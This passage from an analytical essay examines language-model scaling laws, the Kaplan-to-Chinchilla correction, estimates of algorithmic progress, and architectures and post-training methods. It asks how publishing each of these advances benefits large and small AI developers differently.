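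In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, given enough data, doubling the number of parameters lowered loss by about 5%. If a developer divided its compute (*C*) well, loss fell in proportion to *C* to the power of −0.05, so a hundred times the compute would lower it by about a fifth. These trends were regular across more than six orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw no sign of them bending at the top. A developer could therefore predict the loss of a large training run from the results of small ones. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

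Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, which isn't what customers pay for. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the limits of the approach, since most of the abilities that make large models useful don't appear in the small models that researchers use to fit the laws. A manager could learn from a scaling law that the next model would predict text better, but it took a capability result such as GPT-3 to show what better prediction was good for.

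### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The OpenAI experiments also produced a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The best model size grew as *C* to the power of 0.73 and the best amount of data as *C* to the power of 0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only about 1.8 times as much text. The industry followed this rule. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), AI21's Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) all trained on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) trained on 270 billion.

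Twenty-six months after the OpenAI paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the large language models of the time were far too big for their data. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one method, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of several sizes on each. At a fixed budget, a very small model can't make use of all its training text, and a very large one is trained on too little, so loss is lowest at a size in between. That best size grew in proportion to compute to the power of 0.49, and two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter.

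DeepMind tested its rule for dividing compute between model size and training data by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, 5.76×10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023. The comparison was imperfect because it rests on two large runs, and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different mix of text. But it was convincing enough to change practice. DeepMind said it would not release the model, but "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gave other developers the rule for training one like it.

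The third method summarised all the runs in one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text.

These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had none of DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart in the paper. Their fit to those points was

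*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.82 + 482.0/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

DeepMind's fitting software stopped too early, and DeepMind then rounded one exponent in the paper enough to bias the predictions. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, so the practical rule still holds. Four people re-derived the law from a single figure without training anything, which shows how much one figure can disclose. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) was still testing fitting methods on the same runs four years after DeepMind published them.

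### What the correction was worth

Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 6 × 175×10⁹ × 300×10⁹ = 3.15×10²³ FLOP. DeepMind's published formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002, where the second term reflects the limited number of parameters and the third the limited amount of training text. The third term is about four times the second, which indicates that the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

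At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.109 + 0.203, which is again 2.002. Training it takes about 1.2×10²³ FLOP, 2.6 times less than GPT-3. Cottier, in a study for Rethink Priorities, estimated a roughly threefold saving. With the re-estimated constants, though, matching GPT-3 takes about 40 billion parameters and 1.9×10²³ FLOP, which reduces the saving to 1.6 times. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, so the saving would be roughly $5 million to $7 million.

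The same calculation for other models shows how the benefit depends on scale. The first row is the 4.68-billion-parameter model that Kaplan's rule recommends for a budget of 10²¹ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving, original constants | Saving, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's advice for a small budget | 1×10²¹ | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| GPT-3 | 3.2×10²³ | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
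| Gopher | 5.0×10²³ | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6×10²³ | 5.4 times | 2.9 times |

(The last row is the shakiest. That model saw about half a token per parameter, and Besiroglu and his co-authors found that the formula fitted badly for runs with fewer than 0.4.)

The two rules lead to similar choices for small models and increasingly different ones as compute grows, so the correction is a scale-dependent method, as defined earlier. It was very useful to the few companies planning the largest runs but of little use to university groups.

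### Investment confidence and efficiency

One effect of a scaling result is to give readers confidence to invest, which matters only to those with money to invest. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al.) estimates that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.27×10²⁶ FLOP, 221 times the compute used to train Gopher. A company with billions of dollars can use such estimates to plan its chip orders.

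Most of the evidence that scaling laws changed investment comes from Cottier's Rethink Priorities study, and his six-month estimate doesn't separate their effect from that of GPT-3 itself. Cottier adds that OpenAI may have been able to publish both papers later and still be first, though he says he lacks the evidence to be confident. If he is right, OpenAI gained little by publishing when it did, and it gave its rivals a reason to build bigger models.

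Efficiency gains help anyone who trains a model, but as the table shows, they improve performance more for the leaders. Smaller actors gained more from a side effect of the Chinchilla rule, because well-proportioned models are smaller and therefore cheaper to run. The 32-billion-parameter equivalent of GPT-3 needs about 5.5 times fewer operations per token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 64 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte chip, while GPT-3's would need at least five. This helps people who could never train such a model, provided that a developer releases the weights.

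Developers soon went beyond 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises the cost of training but ignores the cost of running the model, so a company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training an even smaller model for longer. Porian and colleagues describe this as increasingly common by 2024. Following the rule also requires more text. Matching GPT-3 this way takes more than twice as many tokens as OpenAI used, so the Chinchilla result moved some of the difficulty from compute to data.

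### Why laboratories don't simply fit their own

This disclosure may not have mattered much, because any competent laboratory can fit its own scaling law with small models. Porian and his co-authors used 1.54×10²⁰ FLOP on a fit that recovered DeepMind's exponent almost exactly and predicted Chinchilla's size to within 15%. Tuning the settings took another 2.04×10²⁰ FLOP. The total is about a 900th of GPT-3's training compute, and eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would finish the work in a day and a half. DeepSeek and others have repeated parts of DeepMind's analysis on their own data, with good reason, since the best ratio of model size to training data seems to vary with the quality of the text.

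The trouble is that OpenAI's experiments in 2020 were about the same size as Porian's and gave the wrong answer. Porian's team began by copying OpenAI's set-up as closely as they could and then corrected one thing at a time:

| Set-up, with each correction added to the last | Exponent for model size | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of OpenAI's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counts the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
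| Shortens the warm-up, the period of gentle steps at the start of training | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Tunes batch size and optimiser settings for each model size | 0.497 | 0.997 |

OpenAI measured an exponent of 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 to account for its large batches. All three faults matter most in small models. The last layer accounts for perhaps a tenth of the compute in the study's larger models and most of it in the smallest. The fixed warm-up was so long that small models reached their optimal compute budget before it ended. DeepMind had blamed a fourth cause, the learning rate decay schedule, which turned out to matter very little.

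The R² values in the right-hand column are the most worrying part. R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, with 1 being a perfect fit, and the wrong law scored 0.999. A laboratory that had made these mistakes would have seen no reason to doubt its result.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis using simulated training curves. They generated curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 models in OpenAI's size range and, as OpenAI had, left out the embedding parameters, the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers. The resulting exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's, although the formula's true exponent was about 0.5. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model, so anyone willing to pay for a series of large runs would have seen the error.

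Porian's team succeeded with little compute, but it also had an advantage over OpenAI because it knew what answer to expect. It could keep correcting the set-up until the results agreed with DeepMind's much larger experiments, then identify which corrections had mattered. Between 2020 and 2022, at least four organisations trained very large models in OpenAI's proportions, using far more compute than the check required. Some may have had private doubts, but if the check had been obvious, they probably would not have spent two or three times as much as they needed to on their most expensive runs.

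More recent work suggests that fitting scaling laws to small runs is still unreliable. When *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* fits only the Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOP, the exponent is about 0.57, which would again lead to oversized models if extrapolated far enough. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines laws fitted to runs that all use the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Chinchilla's form of the law had an average R² of 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50. A developer that trained only at 20 tokens per parameter would therefore know little about the heavily trained small models that companies now sell. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Chinchilla's and Kaplan's. In one test with sparse data, it cut the error on the farthest extrapolation from 9.8 to 1.6, but with fuller data it hardly reduced that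 error.

So the objection is right that publication saved followers little compute, since it spared them only a modest number of small runs, but it is mostly wrong about the value. Publication also spared them a mistake that was hard to notice and grew more expensive as their budgets grew.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Scaling laws for pretraining are now old and widely shared, but those for reinforcement learning are newer and cost more to find. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for it on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning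 models o1 and o3. The study itself, done at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, that much compute would cost more than $800,000. A group with eight GPUs of the kind used in the study would need more than five and a half years to repeat the work.

They measured the share of held-out maths problems that a model solves, *R*, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

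*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute, *C*_mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and *B* is how steeply the score climbs. The formula is useful because it separates a method's ceiling from how quickly the method approaches it. Suppose two methods start at 0.2 and have a *B* of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and gets halfway after 4,000. After 4,000 hours the first leads by 0.44 to 0.40, so a laboratory that compared scores at that point would pick the method with the lower ceiling. The two draw level at 8,000 hours, and by 16,000 the second leads by 0.52 to 0.48.

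Khatri and colleagues found that small batches and short answers looked better early in training but did worse later. Several popular refinements, such as presenting the problems in a particular order, mostly changed how fast the model improved and left its performance ceiling about the same. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers did raise the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61 in the set-up where they first tested it. Another company had already proposed this fix, and most of the final recipe also combines published methods. Meta used its compute to learn which of these methods still help in a long run.

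That knowledge can be stated briefly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with newer work, covers the study in one equation and a few short paragraphs. A follower who reads these can skip most of the comparisons. The researchers also released their curve-fitting code.

The reinforcement learning result is a weaker reason to invest than the pretraining laws. The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve fitted to its first half predicted the second half well, which is an extrapolation by a factor of two. One of DeepMind's methods used runs of at most 3×10²¹ FLOP to choose a model size for a budget almost 200 times larger. The reinforcement learning curve also holds only for one starting model and one set of problems, mostly in mathematics. A developer can use it to decide whether to let a run continue or which of two methods to back, but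 it helps much less in deciding whether to spend a hundred times more.

It also does not settle how to divide a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that pretraining scaling laws take the model's later use as given, while reinforcement learning scaling laws take the starting model as given. It studies both stages together in chess, where researchers can train a model on human games, improve it with reinforcement learning and check every move exactly. A reliable answer for language models would extend the kind of guidance Chinchilla gave for pretraining to the whole of training, and the companies with the largest budgets would again have the most to gain.

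Inference is a third use for additional compute, since a model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a simple method that makes a model continue reasoning by appending the word "Wait" when it is about to stop. More people can use scaling results for inference than for training. Someone who has downloaded a model but could never afford to train one can still use ten times as much compute on a hard question, and a published curve would show whether the improvement was worth the extra compute.

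## Architectures and training algorithms

Scaling laws help a developer choose a model's size, but how much the model learns from each unit of compute depends on its architecture and on the algorithm that adjusts its weights. Developers have published many of the important ideas in both areas, including the transformer, which researchers at Google described in June 2017. OpenAI used it to build the first GPT a year later.

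### What the transformer changed

Before the transformer, many of the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps its memory of the earlier text in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates after each token. Details from a few hundred words back tend to get lost because everything has to fit in that list. Training is also slow on GPUs, which are fast mainly because they do thousands of calculations at once. The memory after token 500 depends on the memory after token 499, so the chip has to work through the text in order.

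A transformer can use any part of the earlier text directly. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, it compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the token "it" can draw on "trophy" in a single step, and could do the same from a thousand words away. During training, the chip can also process every position in the text at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

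### Sparse models, compressed attention and optimisers

Most of a large transformer's weights are in the layers between the attention steps. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through all of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer splits these layers into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training compute depends on the weights in use, so training V3 took about an eighteenth of the compute a dense model of its size would have needed on the same text. All 671 billion weights still have to be in memory, which makes the design much less useful to someone with one or two chips.

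Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares the 2.8 million GPU-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B on more powerful chips. He attributes the difference to V3's architecture and its use of less precise arithmetic. V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for most of the difference by itself. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and its training also took 11 times as many GPU-hours.

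DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention mostly saves memory when the model is running. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. This store can become very large with long texts and many users. DeepSeek's method keeps one compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. DeepSeek reported that the store in its V2 model was 93% smaller than in its earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Multi-query attention, an older technique with the same aim, attracted little interest at first. Josephson explains that researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't scarce, and that it became important only as models grew.

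Optimisers differ in how far they move each weight at each training step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for every weight. AdamW, published in 2017, keeps running averages of the past adjustments to each weight and uses them to set that weight's step size. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that a newer optimiser, Muon, needed about half the compute of AdamW.

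### Which changes mattered

The most cited estimate of overall progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The eight-month halving time in the RAND report describes the same trend. The estimate counts any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic, so it doesn't show which inventions were responsible.

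In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for those inventions. They replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured the compute-equivalent gain of each modern component.

| Newer component | What it replaced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's inputs | Normalising its outputs | 1.87 |
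| AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

(Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, and an activation function is a simple non-linear step between layers.)

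None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than the individual figures suggest. Undoing four kinds of improvement at once would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55 if the gains multiplied, but it reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. The individual gains between the LSTM and the modern transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Testing old parts this way makes each improvement look more important than it was. A follower that adopts several published improvements should therefore expect less than the product of the reported gains.

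The MIT team then added rough figures from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenisers (programs that divide text into tokens). That raised the total to about 76, still only 1/290 of the earlier estimate.

### Gains that grow with compute

They found a possible explanation by training models of different sizes. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and their LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. After subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove, they fitted a curve to each type:

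LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7/*C*^0.067

Transformer in roughly its 2017 form: *L* − 1.9 = 74.9/*C*^0.089

Modern transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2/*C*^0.093

The exponents for the two transformers are close, so the refinements since 2017 seem to help by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Setting the first two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs *f* times as much compute to match a 2017-style transformer trained with compute *C*, where *f* is proportional to *C* to the power of (0.089/0.067 − 1), or about 0.33. Every tenfold increase in *C* therefore roughly doubles this factor.

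Gundlach and colleagues estimate this gain at a factor of about 77 for 2017 compute budgets. Extrapolating to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, gives 1,309. They assume that developers first followed Kaplan's rule for model size and later switched to Chinchilla's, so they split the 1,309 into two factors: 352 for the transformer under Kaplan's rule and 3.7 for the switch. Changes whose effect doesn't depend on scale contribute another factor of about 2.6, bringing the total gain to 3,360.

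Because gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the reconstructed progress (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360 = 7.18 / 8.12), and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

Algorithmic progress appears much slower for developers who have only ever had small compute budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the study estimates algorithmic gains of perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected under Moore's law.

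Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which older model researchers use as a baseline. If a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer each year with more compute, its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, even though they haven't changed. They show no improvement when the baseline is a dense transformer, because the study assumes that mixture-of-experts has a constant gain of 2.

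### How reliable the extrapolation is

The 3,360-fold figure depends heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the result to the largest models requires extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't fix that point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

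The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, and the MIT team found very little comparable work on LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments may have understated the transformer's advantage, because all the training sequences were only 128 tokens long and attention is most useful over long distances.

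The earlier 22,000-fold estimate has problems too. It assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which its lead author, Anson Ho, now calls "clearly false" in the Epoch AI essay. A critique by Parker Whitfill suggests that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 may therefore not need explaining.

Data is the largest omission from the MIT experiments. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. This is compatible with the MIT results because the oldest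 recipe was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, and both studies find that architecture has brought only modest savings at small scale since then.

The gain from mixture-of-experts models may depend on scale more than the MIT team assumed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps rising with compute. If either is right, even more of the progress depended on scale.

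The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Within the range of the MIT team's experiments, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss fell. The two scale-dependent changes also accounted for most of the total in all of the team's sensitivity tests.

### Who gains from a published architecture

The fitted curves give a rough idea of what the transformer was worth to developers of different sizes:

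| Compute available (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 | 1.4×10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 | 6×10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁰ | 280 | 3×10²² |
| 10²² | 1,300 | 1.3×10²⁵ |

Suppose one developer has 10¹⁸ FLOP and another has 10²². If both use LSTMs, their effective compute differs by a factor of 10,000. If both switch to transformers, the gap in LSTM-equivalent compute grows to a factor of about 200,000. The smaller developer now performs as well as it would have with 62 times the compute on an LSTM, but it has fallen further behind. Publishing a scale-dependent architecture therefore lets every developer reach a given level of performance with less compute (the access effect), but it improves performance most for the developers with the most compute (the performance effect).

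A compute-equivalent gain also leaves out part of the benefit to large developers. Patel and Han argue that architecture research's main achievement has been making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and some calculations become too slow. Many innovations since GPT-2 address these problems, which a developer with one small machine hardly notices.

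*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which Josephson co-wrote, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The researchers classified innovations as compute-dependent if their benefits appear only at large scale, then tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The researchers estimated from other papers that the transformer gave a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all gains.

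That percentage is a rough judgement, since the researchers classified methods mainly from the literature and didn't test them across a range of large models. Their definition also doesn't quite fit their best example, the transformer. The MIT experiments show it beating the LSTM several times over even in tiny models, so its benefit doesn't appear only at large scale. This affects how easily small groups can discover such a method, but not who gains most from it afterwards.

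DeepSeek's designs are a more recent test. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, describes an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek's V3, which DeepSeek had published seven months earlier. K2 also uses compressed attention but has more experts. Moonshot is a well-resourced follower, and it adopted the part of DeepSeek's work that would have been least useful to a smaller group. One company is weak evidence about adoption in general, and developers that keep their architectures secret may also have borrowed from DeepSeek.

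### The evidence of fast catch-up

Later developers can match earlier models with much less training compute, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that published architectures mostly help large developers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examined models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score level on a combined benchmark, it tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how quickly this minimum fell. The weighted average was a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. Its overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

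The difference matters for proliferation. If the compute required fell 20-fold a year, the actor with 10²² FLOP in the earlier example would make up its 3,000-fold shortfall in under three years instead of more than seven.

The 60-fold figure is probably too high. Epoch AI warns that such estimates depend on trend lines fitted to only a few models and have sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks. But the sceptics still accept that catch-up is fast. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who disputed MIRI's method, agreed that threefold a year is too low. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

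Architectures can't explain most of that speed. Epoch AI notes that almost six years of 10-fold annual improvement would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although their algorithms aren't very different. Patel and Han found that model recipes alone improved efficiency by 24% a year at the small scale they tested. At that rate, the actor with 10²² FLOP would wait about 37 years. The true wait is presumably shorter because some recipes work better at larger scale, but most of the difference between 37 years and 3 has to come from something other than model recipes.

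MIRI's estimate includes gains from post-training, better data, and training on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI considers better data the most likely explanation for much of the progress, including the past year's, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. It isn't fully convinced, because some studies designed to exclude models trained on other models' answers still found very fast progress.

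Fast catch-up can therefore happen even when architectures favour large developers. Someone who wants last year's capability cheaply benefits from everything developers have learned or released since. Architecture is a necessary part of that, but most architectural knowledge is already public, so the next published improvement to it will usually add little.

### How much compute discovery takes

How easily other groups could find a method themselves depends partly on how much compute it takes to test. Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each of the 36 innovations in his catalogue. The third column below converts some of his figures into time on one machine with eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

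| Method and date of publication | Compute in the experiments (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | 4.0×10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| SwiGLU, February 2020 | 5.6×10²⁰ | 2 days |
| Grouped-query attention, May 2023 | 1.9×10²¹ | 1 week |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, January 2024 | 1.2×10²³ | 14 months |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention, May 2024 | 1.6×10²³ | 19 months |

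The invention that brought the largest gain in the MIT study was one of those that needed the least compute to test. Google's researchers ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips, each much slower than an H100. Publication gave other laboratories an idea they hadn't had, though it saved them almost no compute.

Barnett found that the compute used to test new methods grew 2.53-fold a year, excluding methods that needed hardly any. Hardware performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of testing nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median experiment in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten years on the same eight chips.

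Even so, these sums are small for a company that trains large models. At $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design would have cost about $170,000. The true cost was certainly higher, because Barnett could count only what the papers reported and had to leave out failed attempts. His catalogue also omits post-training methods and anything that closed developers have kept secret.

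Barnett and Josephson disagree about how much export controls slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks countries under US chip restrictions probably have enough hardware to keep inventing algorithms. Josephson expects the restrictions to slow down the most valuable discoveries, since a method that works only at scale may look useless in a small test. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the study that introduced compute-equivalent gain, replied that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson answered that the experiments leading laboratories call small now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

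Barnett and Josephson disagree partly because they count different things. Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, while Josephson focuses on the few that brought most of the gain. The two methods that dominate the MIT reconstruction, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, support different sides. A group with a handful of chips could have seen the transformer's advantage. The mistake in Kaplan's rule was hard to see in small models, and Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla experiments that revealed it took 1.05×10²³ FLOP. Chip restrictions should therefore delay discoveries like Chinchilla more than discoveries like the transformer, and publishing a result that took a lot of compute helps a restricted developer more.

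### How long a method stays exclusive

No one has measured how long a secret architecture remains exclusive, but DeepSeek-V3 shows how quickly developers can adopt published methods. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett identified in the model, DeepSeek developed five and took the other twelve from elsewhere, including six from American companies. One was multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. Researchers at Meta used 3.85×10²³ FLOP to develop it, more than for any other method in the catalogue, and published it at the end of April 2024. Eight months later, DeepSeek included its own version in V3.

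DeepSeek still ran its own tests of published methods. Its multi-token prediction experiments used 1.74×10²³ FLOP, almost half as much as Meta's. Its new tests of a 2022 method for training models to fill gaps in the middle of a text took about a third more compute than the original work. Followers can learn what to try from a published method, but careful ones still check that it works with their own models and data. Small groups can't run such checks for the methods that need the most compute, which is another reason why large followers benefit more from publication.

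If Google had kept the transformer secret, its advantage over rivals still using LSTMs would have grown as everyone trained with more compute, even without further research. The compute used for notable models increases about fourfold a year, so on the MIT team's fitted curves, the transformer's gain over an LSTM would have risen from 77 to about 190 in two years. Secrecy would have delayed proliferation, but it would also have given competitors a growing reason to try to find out what Google was using.

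If Google had not published the transformer, other developers would probably have found it. Forethought argues that methods whose advantage depends on scale become easier to discover as budgets grow. A poorly implemented transformer might today be only 100 times better than an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times better, but nobody would overlook a hundredfold gain. An unpublished method could also leak before anyone rediscovered it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the experts they consulted considered human sources, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or among friends, highly feasible routes for attackers of every skill level.

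Rising experiment costs, however, mean that fewer groups can now afford to find the next method independently. As research budgets grow each year, universities and small companies find it harder to rediscover a secret method, while a rival with a frontier cluster can still test the same idea for a tiny fraction of its training budget. A frontier developer that withholds an expensive, scale-dependent method probably delays smaller groups much longer than it delays its closest competitors.

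## Post-training and inference methods

A developer can often make a finished model much more capable for a small fraction of its training cost, either by training the weights further or by changing only how the model runs. Most of these methods also work on models that somebody else trained, so a newly published method can improve models whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Ways to improve a finished model

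Fine-tuning is the simplest kind of further training. The developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In low-rank adaptation, one of the post-training insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, the developer fine-tunes the model by freezing its original weights and training a small correction to them. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the correction is the product of two thin blocks, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, the developer trains only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many, which takes much less memory.

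Learning from human preferences has more steps. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, people wrote about 13,000 examples of how to follow instructions, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. People then compared several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model, a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Davidson and colleagues estimate that all of this took 0.31% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

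Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs no reward model, because a program can check each maths answer or test each piece of code. The developer can therefore generate as many attempts as it can pay for.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged. A user can ask the model to reason step by step, or have it answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. Software built around the model, often called scaffolding, can divide a task into parts, pass them to copies of the model and return any error messages so the copies can try again.

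### Measured gains and costs

In a 2023 survey, Davidson et al. estimated the compute-equivalent gain of many such methods. The table gives running cost as a multiple of the cost of an ordinary answer.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
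| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
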